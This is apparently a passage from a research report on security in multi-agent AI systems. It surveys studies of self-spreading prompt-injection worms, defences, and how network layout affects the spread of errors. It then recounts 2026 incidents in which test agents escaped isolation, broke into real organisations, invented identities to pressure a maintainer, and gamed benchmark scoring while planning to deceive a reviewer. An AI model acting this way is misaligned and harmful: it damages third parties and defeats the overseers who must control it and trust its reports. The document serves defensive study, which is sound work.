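When agents share notes or message one another freely, an attacker can make them spread an injected instruction. Suppose the hidden instruction in the supplier's document also tells the company's agent to repeat the whole instruction in every message it sends to other agents. Each agent that obeys passes the instruction on, so it can reach companies that have never dealt with the supplier.

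### What an instruction needs in order to spread

To make each new copy, an agent has to read the instruction, obey it and reproduce it where another agent will read it. If any step fails, that chain ends. Security researchers call such an instruction a worm, after the programs that copy themselves from computer to computer. This kind of worm is only text, which agents copy with permissions they already have, whereas the worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) is a program that uses a model to break into computers. A text worm also differs from a useful method that agents share of their own accord, without an attacker.

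A copied instruction can travel in a message, which the next agent reads at once but may forget when the conversation ends. It can also stay in shared memory, such as notes or rules that many agents consult, until someone removes it. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) describes such an incident, where outsiders could edit the document that set an agent's rules. The altered rules led the agent to try to shut down other agents, remove users and pass the rules on. Wibowo and Polyzos recommend both controlling who can write to memory and checking what an agent retrieves from it.

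Email, web pages and public code can carry a self-copying instruction from one company to another. AgentHopper, a demonstration covered in *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), stored its instruction in code repositories and used them to spread it among coding assistants.

### The experiments of 2024

In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built a mail assistant and attacked it with a worm they named Morris II, after a 1988 internet worm. The assistant stored incoming mail in a database and looked up related messages whenever it drafted an email, so one malicious email could affect many later drafts. That email contained text to make the model obey, along with requests to copy the instructions into the draft and add private information from other emails. The draft carried both the instructions and the stolen data to the next recipient, whose assistant stored the email in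 turn.

In tests on real emails from the energy company Enron, the worm compromised a new assistant about once for every five emails the model generated. To avoid releasing the worm, the researchers worked only in a laboratory and didn't test commercial products, so their figure doesn't measure how well Microsoft's or Google's assistants would have resisted. *Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) repeated the attack with newer open models, including one from December 2024, and reported that it still worked.

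In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) studied how malicious instructions spread through messages between agents. They built chains of agents on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo. The first agent read an infected email, PDF or web page, and the later ones did jobs such as summarising and editing. They compared a self-copying instruction with one that only asked the first agent to relay a command. When each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation, the relayed command rarely got past the second agent, while the self-copying instruction could continue down the chain. Its success rate was still about 20% lower than when all agents saw the full history, because it stopped spreading if one agent failed to copy it.

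GPT-4o was better at recognising the attacks, but GPT-3.5 was infected less often overall. Many attacks on GPT-3.5 failed because it garbled the instruction or did nothing. Lee and Tiwari conclude that a more capable model can do more damage once an attacker has hijacked it.

They also simulated a town of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs. Each agent retrieved three memories at a time, chosen partly by how important a model had rated them. When the worm manipulated these ratings, it infected all 10 agents in about 5 turns and all 50 in about 11. Without the manipulation, the number of infected agents soon fell to zero. An agent that had obeyed the instruction once kept spreading it only if its memory system retrieved it again.

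*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used an altered image instead of text. The agents ran on LLaVA-1.5, a small open model that can interpret images, and each kept an album of images it had recently seen. In every round, the software paired the agents at random. One agent picked an image from its album and asked a question about it, and the other answered and saved the image. The researchers altered one image so that agents would pick it whatever the topic and then produce harmful text the researchers had chosen.

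In groups of 256 agents, more than 99% had produced the text by the 24th round. In a run with a million agents, almost all had done so before the 32nd. The paper presents this run as starting from a single infected agent, but according to its description of the experiment, the researchers put the image into 1,024 albums to reduce computation. Ordinary text injections infected no agents in the group of 256, so the experiment isn't evidence that a sentence could have spread the same way.

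### The equation behind Agent Smith

Gu and colleagues model the image as an infectious disease, using these quantities:

- *c* is the share of agents that carry the image.
- β, the infection rate, is the chance that a carrier asking a question passes the image to an agent that doesn't have it.
- γ, the recovery rate, is the chance that a carrier loses the image in a given round, for example because newer images push it out of the album.

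In a random pair, the chance that the questioner carries the image and the answerer doesn't is *c*(1 − *c*). There are half as many pairs as agents, so new infections raise the share of carriers by β*c*(1 − *c*)/2 per round, while recoveries lower it by γ*c*. For a large group, this gives

d*c*/d*t* = β*c*(1 − *c*)/2 − γ*c*

While carriers are rare, nearly everyone they meet is uninfected, and their number grows at a rate of β/2 − γ. If β is at most 2γ, the image dies out. Otherwise the share levels off when infections and recoveries balance, which happens at

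*c* = 1 − 2γ/β

With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, the share of agents carrying the image settles at 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 75%, though individual agents keep losing it and catching it again. A carrier misbehaves with probability α in each round, so the share of agents that are infected in the paper's sense, *p*, is α*c*. When α is 1, *p* follows the same equation as *c* and also settles at 75%. When α is 0.5, it settles at 37.5%.

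The size of the group has little effect on how fast the image spreads. In this example, an image that starts with one carrier reaches half of a group of one million agents after about 47 rounds, and half of a group of one billion only 23 rounds later. By the same equation, the million-agent run would have needed at least 14 more rounds if it had actually started from one agent.

An imperfect defence can also stop the spread, because a worm dies out unless each infected agent infects more than one other, on average, before recovering. If a filter blocked three-quarters of the transmissions in the example, β would fall from 0.8 to 0.2 and the image would die out, although the agents infected in the meantime may already have done harm. The same filter would be far too weak against data theft, where a single success may be enough.

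Several of the assumptions fail in deployed systems:

- Agents don't meet at random. Most deal repeatedly with the same few partners, so the layout of the group affects how far a worm gets.
- An agent can reach more than one other agent at a time. Thousands may read the same post or shared note.
- The rates don't stay constant. They differ between models and tasks, attackers can revise their text, and people who notice an outbreak can switch agents off.
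- The equation describes averages in a large group and ignores chance. In the example, an image with a single initial carrier would disappear about one time in six before it took hold.

### Tests on agents from 2026

Newer experiments use agents that people already use. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked OpenClaw, the open-source personal agent, on an isolated network. An infected agent tried to persuade a second agent to copy the worm into the instruction file it loads at the start of every session. When this worked, the second agent ran the attacker's command at startup and passed the worm on in shared chats.

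The researchers ran 2,250 trials with five models. They counted a trial as a success only if the agent saved the worm, ran the command after a restart and then passed the worm on. The infected agent could make three attempts of up to eight turns each. The success rate ranged from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5 and averaged 63%. It also depended on how the worm travelled. The researchers separately tested longer chains of up to five hops between agents, using Minimax-M2.5, the model that complied most often.

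| What the infected agent sent | Success rate, five models | Average chain length, Minimax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A link to a web page with the instruction | 51% | 4.1 hops |
| A recommendation for a malicious skill | 82% | 4.8 hops |
| The instruction itself, as text | 55% | 3.0 hops |

The instruction weakened as each model reworded it, changing from a coordinator's order to a peer agent's suggestion. But a web page or skill stayed the same no matter how many agents passed it on.

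Agents never removed the worm by themselves once they had saved it. In all 90 trials that tested this, the worm was still there after five restarts. This means γ in the equation is close to zero until a person cleans the file, so a worm could keep spreading even if the model rarely obeys it. In the October tests of crews, 1.5% of injections worked against Claude Fable 5. As a rough illustration, if β is 0.015, a worm would still spread if carriers kept it for more than about 133 rounds on average.

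None of the five models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and both obeyed the worm's instructions every time. But these are small models that were already old, and the paper doesn't give the number of trials. Zha and Wang attacked three agent frameworks, which they left unnamed while the developers worked on fixes. In each one, a single message infected a chain of three agents without further human action, and a worm could also cross from one framework to another. The worm spread by exploiting a feature that starts the agents at set times to read a file of pending tasks. These results make worms a realistic threat to agents on cheaper models, but they don't show how well one would spread among agents on the strongest models.

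#### Which permissions stop a worm

In one of the three frameworks, Zha and Wang found that removing an agent's permission to send messages stopped it from spreading the worm but not from keeping it, and removing its permission to write files did the opposite. To stop both, they had to remove both permissions, which left the agent unable to do its normal work.

In the OpenClaw tests, Zhang and colleagues restricted the commands an agent could run. The attacker's command never ran, but the worm still infected the agent and spread nearly as often as before. An owner who saw only a log of blocked commands might think the attack had failed while the agent went on infecting others. Written warnings in the agent's instructions lowered the success rate from 65% to 37% at best. Only a sandbox that discarded changes to the startup file stopped the worm completely.

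The researchers also examined 50 configuration files from real OpenClaw users on GitHub, and none of them turned on the sandbox or restricted commands. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that this shows poor adoption of the safeguards, but doesn't prove that an attacker could exploit every running agent. The same caution applies to a projection by Zhang and colleagues that a worm could infect at least 95% of 40,000 OpenClaw agents even if owners cleaned up 5% of infections in each cycle. The projection assumes that every agent has five equally vulnerable contacts and that the laboratory success rates hold everywhere.

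Zha and Wang propose a defence that keeps the agent's permissions but limits when it can use them. Software outside the model records when the agent has read untrusted text, then blocks risky actions such as changing startup files or messaging other agents. It also stops the agent from reloading a file that may contain copied instructions. Zha and Wang prove that no worm can complete its cycle under these rules, provided the software detects every read and tracks every contaminated file.

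This could disrupt ordinary work in a mesh, where agents constantly read text from strangers and then have to reply. The researchers say that such work continued in their tests, but they report no figures for completed tasks.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents modelled on Reddit, opened in early 2026 and is a large real-world mesh. Agents with different owners read and answer one another's posts, and some run on OpenClaw, so a post could lead an agent to run a command on its owner's computer. According to *Got a Secret?* (2026), more than two million agents registered within weeks. Far fewer were active. In *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs (2026) collected 228,684 posts from about 39,500 accounts, covering the first 17 days.

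The site exposed its users' credentials early on. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) cites a report by the security firm Wiz on 1.5 million exposed API keys, secret codes that programs use to identify themselves. Another report it cites found that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent on the site. An attacker with that access could post under a trusted agent's name without hijacking its model. Meta acquired Moltbook in March, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026).

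10a Labs classified 18.28% of the posts as harmful, but most of these contained manipulative rhetoric, the category in which human reviewers disagreed most with the automatic classifier. Only 1.48% were explicitly malicious, such as those asking agents to reveal passwords, run commands or install untrusted skills. Even so, an agent that read 100 randomly chosen posts would have about a 77% chance of seeing at least one of these. Attackers could also flood the site, as two spam campaigns did, peaking at about 5,000 posts in one minute.

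Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, found that only 3.7% of the attacks on Moltbook were prompt injection, while 31.9% were social engineering. Hostile posts received six times as much engagement as normal ones. But conversations were shallow and just 4.1% of interactions were mutual, which would slow a worm that needs several turns to persuade each new agent. *Got a Secret?* describes Moltbook's agents as changing little in response to one another and only sometimes objecting to risky instructions.

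These findings show that agents on Moltbook often met hostile instructions, which is only the first of the three steps. They don't show that agents obeyed an instruction and reposted it, and that other agents then did the same, so nobody has demonstrated self-sustaining spread there. Repeated posts would not prove this, because people can post through agent accounts and one person with a script can produce thousands of copies. Researchers would need records from the agents themselves to follow an instruction through several generations.

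### False identities, signatures and filters

Agents in a mesh also need to verify each other's identity. In the A2A protocol, an agent publishes a description of itself called an agent card. An attacker can publish a card in the name of a company's supplier. If the company doesn't check the card, its agent may send confidential orders to the attacker or follow the attacker's instructions. Wibowo and Polyzos argue that open networks need a "zero-trust" design, in which agents don't trust another agent just because it belongs to the network.

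A signed identity solves part of this problem. The supplier's agent signs each message with a secret key, and the recipient checks the signature with a matching public key. An outsider can't forge the signature or alter the message unnoticed. After an outbreak, the companies can trace which agents sent the worm and block them. Signatures don't help if an attacker steals the key, which the exposed database on Moltbook made possible. They also don't show whether the agent's owner is honest, or whether one person controls thousands of agents with valid keys.

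As in a crew, a hijacked agent can still sign harmful messages. Of the 36 backup configurations in the OpenClaw study, 29 required anyone connecting to the agent to authenticate. Authentication would not have stopped the worm, which ran in sessions that were already authenticated. Signatures are also harder to organise in a mesh than in a crew like the one Paul and Nandy tested, where a single operator can issue all the keys. Companies in a mesh would first have to agree on whose keys to accept and who can revoke them.

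Cohen and colleagues built a filter that compares what a model reads with what it writes and blocks the output if the two are too similar, since a self-copying instruction has to appear in both. In their tests it caught every worm and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless cases. It also worked against worms unlike those it was designed for. The filter has much less text to compare if an agent passes on only a link or the name of a skill. Zha and Wang also designed their worms to keep working after models had summarised or reworded them.

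Hermes Agent, a rival to OpenClaw, checks new skills with a scanner that has more than 65 rules. The scanner blocked the original malicious skills from *AgentWorm* every time, but it let through every version that the researchers rewrote to avoid its rules, and 57% of those attacks succeeded. Lee and Tiwari labelled each message that came from an agent so that the next agent would not mistake it for a user's request. This worked well only in combination with other defences.

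Even a filter that can end most outbreaks may fail if every agent uses it, because a version of the worm that gets past it on one agent will probably get past it on the others.

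## Whether the layout of a group contains or spreads damage

A worm or a false report can only travel between agents that exchange messages, so a developer can limit the damage by deciding which agents may send messages to which. Researchers call this arrangement the group's topology, or layout.

### Four layouts

Suppose a company uses ten agents to deal with its suppliers. It could arrange them in four common ways:

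- In a chain, each agent hands its result to the next. One reads a supplier's document, another extracts the prices, and so on until the tenth updates the company's website.
- In a star, nine agents read documents from different suppliers and report to an orchestrator in the middle.
- In a hierarchy, an orchestrator directs three managers, and each manager directs two readers.
- In a full mesh, all ten agents can message one another directly, for example to debate which supplier is cheapest.

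A chain or star of *n* agents has *n* − 1 direct links, as does a hierarchy in which every agent below the top has one superior. A full mesh links every pair, so it has *n*(*n* − 1)/2. With ten agents, the first three layouts have 9 links each and a full mesh has 45. "Full mesh" describes only which agents can communicate, and an open network of agents with different owners rarely connects every pair.

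Fewer links usually slow an injected instruction down, but their arrangement matters too. The instruction needs nine steps to get from one end of the chain to the other, while two steps are enough between any two agents in the star. *From Spark to Fire* (2026), a study of how errors spread in groups, gives a formula that takes this into account. It extends the idea behind the Agent Smith equation from random meetings to fixed links. While few agents are affected, their number changes in each round by a factor of up to about

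1 − δ + βρ

Here β is the rate at which an affected agent passes the error to each neighbour, and δ is the rate at which agents recover. The value ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of links between agents, so it depends only on the layout. It is high when agents have many neighbours that are themselves well connected. The table applies the formula to the ten agents, with invented rates of β = 0.1 and δ = 0.25.

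| Layout | Direct links | Average steps between two agents | ρ | Change in affected agents per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 9 | 3.7 | 1.92 | −6% |
| Hierarchy | 9 | 2.6 | 2.24 | −3% |
| Star | 9 | 1.8 | 3.00 | +5% |
| Full mesh | 45 | 1.0 | 9.00 | +65% |

In the star, the outer agents are linked only to the orchestrator, so the error stops spreading if the orchestrator rejects it. If an attacker hijacks the orchestrator, the error can reach all nine other agents in one step. The orchestrator is also a single point of failure, whereas a full mesh can lose any one agent and keep working.

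The formula assumes that agents are equally easy to mislead in every layout, which may be wrong. In the runs that *From Spark to Fire* observed, errors built up faster in groups with a hub than in decentralised ones, the reverse of the order in the table. Agents may believe an orchestrator more readily than a peer.

### Groups with one faulty member

In an early experiment on layouts, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, put one faulty agent into each of six existing systems. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes, or inserted mistakes into its messages. The systems ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and worked on programming, arithmetic, translation and the comparison of written answers. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average loss of performance was:

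- 23.7 points in linear systems, where each agent passes its work to the next
- 10.5 points in flat systems, where agents talk back and forth as equals
- 5.5 points in hierarchical systems, where a higher-level agent oversees others that also talk to one another

The order was the same for both models and both kinds of fault. The size of the losses is less certain, because the paper's conclusion reports losses of 12.1% and 9.2% for hierarchical systems under the two kinds of fault, and those can't average 5.5%.

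The systems differed in their roles, prompts and numbers of agents as well as their layout. Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchical systems' advantage to the higher-level agent, which always saw several answers to the same problem. A hierarchy without this duplicate work might not get the same benefit. Losses also depended on the task, averaging 22.6 points in programming but only 4.7 in translation.

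In the main tests, the faulty agent carried out tasks rather than assigning them. In two of the systems, the researchers also corrupted the agent that assigned tasks, and the results were worse. In one of them, MetaGPT, programming accuracy was 26.8% with a faulty programmer and 22.0% with a faulty product manager.

### NetSafe and the position of the attacker

Yu, Wang and colleagues varied the layout more cleanly in *NetSafe* (2025, first released in October 2024). They connected six GPT-4o-mini agents, one of which tried to talk the others into wrong answers. In every round, each honest agent read its neighbours' answers and could revise its own. The table shows the five honest agents' average accuracy in the first round, before the misinformation spread, and in the tenth.

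| Layout | True-or-false facts | Commonsense questions | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 93.5% → 84.2% | 64.9% → 65.4% | 86.6% → 83.7% |
| Ring | 93.9% → 78.2% | 63.9% → 61.4% | 87.1% → 83.9% |
| Hierarchy (binary tree) | 93.9% → 75.0% | 63.2% → 57.5% | 87.6% → 83.0% |
| Star | 95.0% → 66.8% | 64.1% → 53.5% | 86.7% → 84.8% |
| Full mesh | 94.1% → 80.4% | 63.6% → 58.3% | 87.1% → 85.8% |

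Yu and colleagues conclude that highly connected groups are more vulnerable. Their figures only partly support this, because the full mesh had the most links but ended with better results than the hierarchy on all three tasks.

The attacker's position may explain more than the layout. The paper reports how central the attacker was in each network, and these values match an attacker at the end of the chain, at the top of the hierarchy and in the middle of the star. They also imply that the outer agents in this star had some links to one another. The star's poor result therefore mostly shows what a hijacked orchestrator can do. It doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues, whose hierarchical systems had a faulty worker under a sound superior. *Topology Matters* (2025), a study of how private data leaks between agents, varies the positions of both the attacker and its target for this reason.

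Links can carry corrections as well as errors. When the attacker in NetSafe defended prejudiced statements, the honest agents recognised almost all of the statements as biased in every layout. They also changed some of the attacker's answers, and its accuracy rose from 4.7% to 22.8% in the full mesh but never exceeded 10.9% in the hierarchy. GPT-4o-mini presumably recognises a crude stereotype more easily than a plausible false fact, so extra links help when honest agents can tell the attacker is wrong.

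Another experiment found little difference between a chain and a star. In *G-Safeguard* (2025), an attacker agent argued for a given answer to commonsense questions in groups running on Llama 3.1 70B. After three rounds of discussion, the failure rate had risen from 27.4% to 52.2% in the chain and from 31.9% to 55.6% in the star. A defence that detects suspicious agents from the pattern of messages and then changes their links reduced the final rates to 35.3% in the chain and 34.0% in the star, a much larger difference than the one between the two layouts.

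*TopoSHIELD* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also changes the layout while a group is working. It reports 58% less toxic output on GPT-4o, with a task success rate above 90%.

### A controlled comparison from 2026

*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 designs on the same browser, desktop and programming tasks. The designs differed only in the agents' roles, tools, links and memory. The attacker was a user who openly asked for something harmful, so the results measure how well a design preserves a model's refusals, not how well it resists hidden instructions. The table shows the share of harmful tasks that GPT-4o completed.

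| Design | Browser | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0% | 9.4% |
| Orchestrator with one executor (three versions) | 3.0–5.0% | 14.4–25.0% |
| Orchestrator with two to four specialists | 27.0–38.0% | 17.5–25.6% |

In the browser tests, the single agent refused 75% of the harmful requests at the planning stage, while the orchestrators with specialists refused only 40% to 45%. When an orchestrator did not refuse, it divided the task into small steps, such as filling in a field or clicking a button. A specialist that sees only one of these steps has little reason to refuse it.

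In one of the safer browser designs, the orchestrator reviewed the situation after every action. This design completed 3% of the harmful tasks and, like the single agent, 92.9% of the harmless ones. In programming, it completed 25% of the harmful tasks, so a company can't assume that a design that is safe for one job is safe for another. The desktop results are not very informative, because the agents completed at most 2% of the harmless tasks.

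Hagag and colleagues ran the browser tests on six models and report that whether a design made agents more or less vulnerable, and by how much, also depended partly on the model. Across all their tests, most multi-agent designs were more vulnerable than a single agent, but no design was always the safest.

### Error amplification

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, studied ordinary mistakes, with no attacker involved. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and software repair. In the groups they called independent, agents worked alone and the system joined their answers without comparing them. The other groups had an orchestrator, direct debate between agents, or both.

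| Layout | Error amplification | Tasks failed | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 53.4% | 7.2 |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 63.0% | 11.4 |
| Full mesh with debate | 7.8 | 52.3% | 26.1 |
| Star | 4.4 | 53.7% | 27.7 |
| Star with some direct links | 5.1 | 54.8% | 44.3 |

The figure of 17.2 estimates how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on records of the agents' runs. It doesn't mean that independent agents failed 17 times as often, which would be impossible because a single agent already failed more than half the tasks. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of failed tasks at about 1.1 to 1.3. The average failure rates in the table give a ratio of 1.18 for independent agents and close to 1 for the other groups. In the paper's statistical model, error amplification was not a significant predictor of performance on its own.

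Groups in which an orchestrator or other agents checked the work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, and 31.4% fewer in financial analysis. Groups whose agents worked independently made 4.6% more errors than a single agent. On average, the groups that checked their work completed about as many tasks as a single agent but needed roughly four to six times as many turns.

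*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) models how a check can help. Suppose ten agents each do one part of a job, each part has a 5% chance of an error, and any uncaught error makes the whole job fail. Without checks, the job fails 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of the time. If a reviewer catches 80% of the errors, the chance of an uncaught error in each part falls to 1% and the job fails about 10% of the time.

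The model assumes that errors are independent and that the reviewer's detection rate stays constant. Neither assumption is safe under attack, because an attacker can look for a kind of error that the reviewer misses and use it in every part of the job.

### When a group is safer than one agent

A single agent with every permission can carry out a whole attack after one successful injection. In a group of agents, a reviewer, a vote or a limit on permissions can still stop the attack.

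Huang and colleagues tested two forms of review in a three-agent programming system. They told each agent to challenge the others' work and added an inspector that read and corrected every message. Faulty instructions to one agent had reduced accuracy from 76.2% to 43.3%, and the two measures together raised it to 75.0%, recovering 96.4% of the loss. However, the system was linear, and the loss had been especially large in that layout.

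Majority voting can help when agents fail independently. If each of five agents has a 10% chance of following an injected instruction, the chance that at least three follow it is only 0.86%. This calculation doesn't hold even roughly unless the agents use different models or different sources. Five copies of one model that read the same document may well all obey the instruction or all ignore it, and then the majority would be wrong almost 10% of the time.

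A group's layout and the way it makes decisions are separate design choices. *Corrupting Ties* (2026), which tested how bias spreads among five agents, used majority votes in fully connected groups but a single designated decision-maker in the star, chain and ring. An attacker must win three votes to control the majority, but only has to mislead the deciding agent to control a star. Comparisons of layouts may therefore partly measure the effect of these decision rules.

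Dividing privileges among agents can work even if none of them notices the attack. An agent that reads the supplier's document but has no mail tool and no access to confidential files can't send those files to anyone. This protection fails if the agent's report can make another agent act for it, as in Triedman and colleagues' crews. The company could let the first agent pass on only product numbers and prices, and have ordinary software reject anything else. If hijacked, that agent could still report a false price, but it couldn't request a new action.

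Limits on data can reduce harm in several layouts. *AgentSafe* (2025) tested a tiered system for managing agents' data in groups of 4 to 10 agents, arranged as chains, rings, hierarchies and full meshes. Groups with the system did better than unprotected groups in every layout. In a ring of nine agents, for example, the system lowered the paper's risk score from 77.67 to 45.82.

### When the extra agents add little protection

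Shared context can defeat a review even when the reviewer has separate permissions. If the reviewer reads the injected text along with the work, an attacker can target both agents with the same text. Huang and colleagues found that a false comment saying a bug had been fixed could lead all six systems to accept the faulty code. A reviewer that ran its own tests on the code would have had evidence independent of the comment.

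Using two different models helps if an attack has to get past both. It may not help if the weaker one reads outside material first, as in the mixed crews of the OMNI-LEAK tests.

If agents trust each other by default, the remaining benefit is lost. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) argue in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* that splitting a task can remove a check that a single agent would make on its own work. If one agent takes a customer number from a conversation and another uses it to open an account, the second may assume the number is valid and lack the context to check it. Their evidence is an AI-assisted analysis of possible threats, not an experiment, but Hagag and colleagues measured a similar problem when refusals were lost among their specialist agents.

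If a document gives a false bank account for paying the supplier, a second agent that rereads the document can't reliably catch it. A program without a language model can catch the change by comparing the account with the company's existing records.

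## Agents that left their test environments in 2026

To control which agents exchange messages, a developer has to know every route they can communicate through. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a route nobody had planned, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed soon afterwards that single agents in their own tests had also targeted real organisations.

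The agents in these cases were trying to complete test tasks, and no attacker had hidden instructions in what they read. The cases therefore show what an agent can do without being hijacked, and what changes when many agents can exchange messages.

### Three events that people call an escape

When people say that an agent escaped from its sandbox, they may mean any of three things:

- The agent broke the isolation by exploiting a flaw in software. OpenAI's agents did this.
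- The agent found a path that someone had left open by mistake. Anthropic's test machines had an internet connection that Anthropic believed was off.
- The agent used a permission that someone had granted on purpose, but in a way they had not foreseen. AISI gave its agents internet access, and some of them used it against real people.

Developers can repair a software flaw or close an open path, but a permission that the test needs has to stay, perhaps with tighter limits. The three events also differ in what they show about the agent, because breaking isolation takes hacking skill, while using an open path may take none.

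One incident can include all three. OpenAI's agents left notes for one another in a service they had permission to use, then broke out through flaws in that service. They also used a computer rented from the cloud firm Modal, where a customer had accidentally let anyone on the internet run code, according to Modal's technology chief (quoted in Willison, 2026).

### Anthropic's tests: a path left open

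After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, everything was simulated and Claude had no internet access. Claude did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided the test environment. Anthropic had also switched off the classifiers and monitoring it uses for released models, although the tested models had been through their usual safety training.

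Three models were involved:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs because its web address matched the name of the fictional target. It took passwords and keys and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, its written reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real, but it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which Python programmers download code. The fictional company's instructions told staff to install a package of that name, which did not exist until Claude created it. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.
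- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application with well-known techniques. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

One of the 15 systems belonged to a security firm that automatically installs new packages to check them for malware. Claude obtained the firm's credentials this way and used them to get further into its systems, though it had never chosen the firm as a target. A single agent can therefore harm many organisations without any other agent if it puts something harmful where other people's software will collect it.

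Mythos 5 nearly stopped. Early in the run, it reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real, but it then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' date was in 2026.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the total includes every run in which Claude could have gone online. In many of them it may never have looked for a way out, so the rate doesn't measure how often Claude would misuse an open connection. The low rate made the incidents easy to miss. Anthropic had reached two of the victims by the time of its post, and neither had noticed the break-in.

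### AISI's tests: internet access granted on purpose

AISI wanted to find out the most its agents could do, so it gave them access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters, according to its *Incident Report*. Out-Law reported that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online.

Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, Cyber Daily reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing the models by these counts would be fair only if each had a similar number of runs. One run could also include several actions.

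In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, according to Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. The maintainer could have mistaken the single agent for a group of people who all wanted the same change.

The technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes, says the attempts failed and caused no known harm. It dates the activity to 25–28 July and describes two test challenges, although AISI's blog post mentions only one. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* says AISI had not expected behaviour this severe.

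The rates of misbehavior in AISI's test and Anthropic's review aren't comparable. AISI's agents misbehaved in about 8% of runs, a far higher share than in Anthropic's review, but AISI ran a few difficult challenges with internet access as part of the test, while Anthropic searched a large archive of many kinds of run. Anthropic's six runs led to three real break-ins, while AISI's test did no known damage.

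### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each agent worked in its own isolated container with no direct internet connection. The agents installed software from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran inside its research network. Many of them shared one login to the store, and they could write to it as well as read from it.

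OpenAI's technical report, published in August 2026, traces the attack back to training runs in the spring.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | An agent leaves a note in the store asking for a missing file. Other agents find such notes and add their own |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through a flaw in the store |
| 26–27 June | Agents become administrators of the store. An alert leads staff to the agents' message board, but they decide that the test need not stop |
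| 4–7 July | Heavy traffic from agents crashes the store. OpenAI rebuilds it, removes the shared login, blocks the known flaws and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through another flaw and set up new message boards |
| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face users' access keys on a public page and posts them to the board |
| 11 July | An agent uploads a dataset that makes a Hugging Face server reveal its own passwords. Less than 12 hours later, another runs commands on the company's servers |
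| 12–13 July | Agents gain administrator-level access and copy private code before Hugging Face locks them out |
| 19–20 July | An alert about the store leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the attack |

Like the supplier's document, the uploaded dataset was a file from an outsider that a trusted system processed. But it exploited ordinary software rather than a language model.

Agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets for Hugging Face and copied four private code repositories. They also took credentials for its cloud accounts, internal network and staff messaging. One agent changed a private repository, but the change never reached the product. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

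Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

#### The agents and the two models

Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research examined the records with OpenAI's permission. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the period up to 13 July. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, about 1,200 used the main message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack.

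About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The research model's agents developed the main techniques, and the GPT-5.6 Sol agents sometimes reused them. For example, one GPT-5.6 Sol agent repeated the command-running attack on a different server, and another used a credential from the board to read ten protected rows of data.

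Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the expected answers. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected a reviewer to check how they had obtained the answers, so they looked for a way to deceive the reviewer.

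METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, while OpenAI's own report puts more weight on the search for solutions. The attack was unnecessary even for cheating, because OpenAI was not running the check that the agents expected. The agents could have submitted the calculated answers and received full marks.

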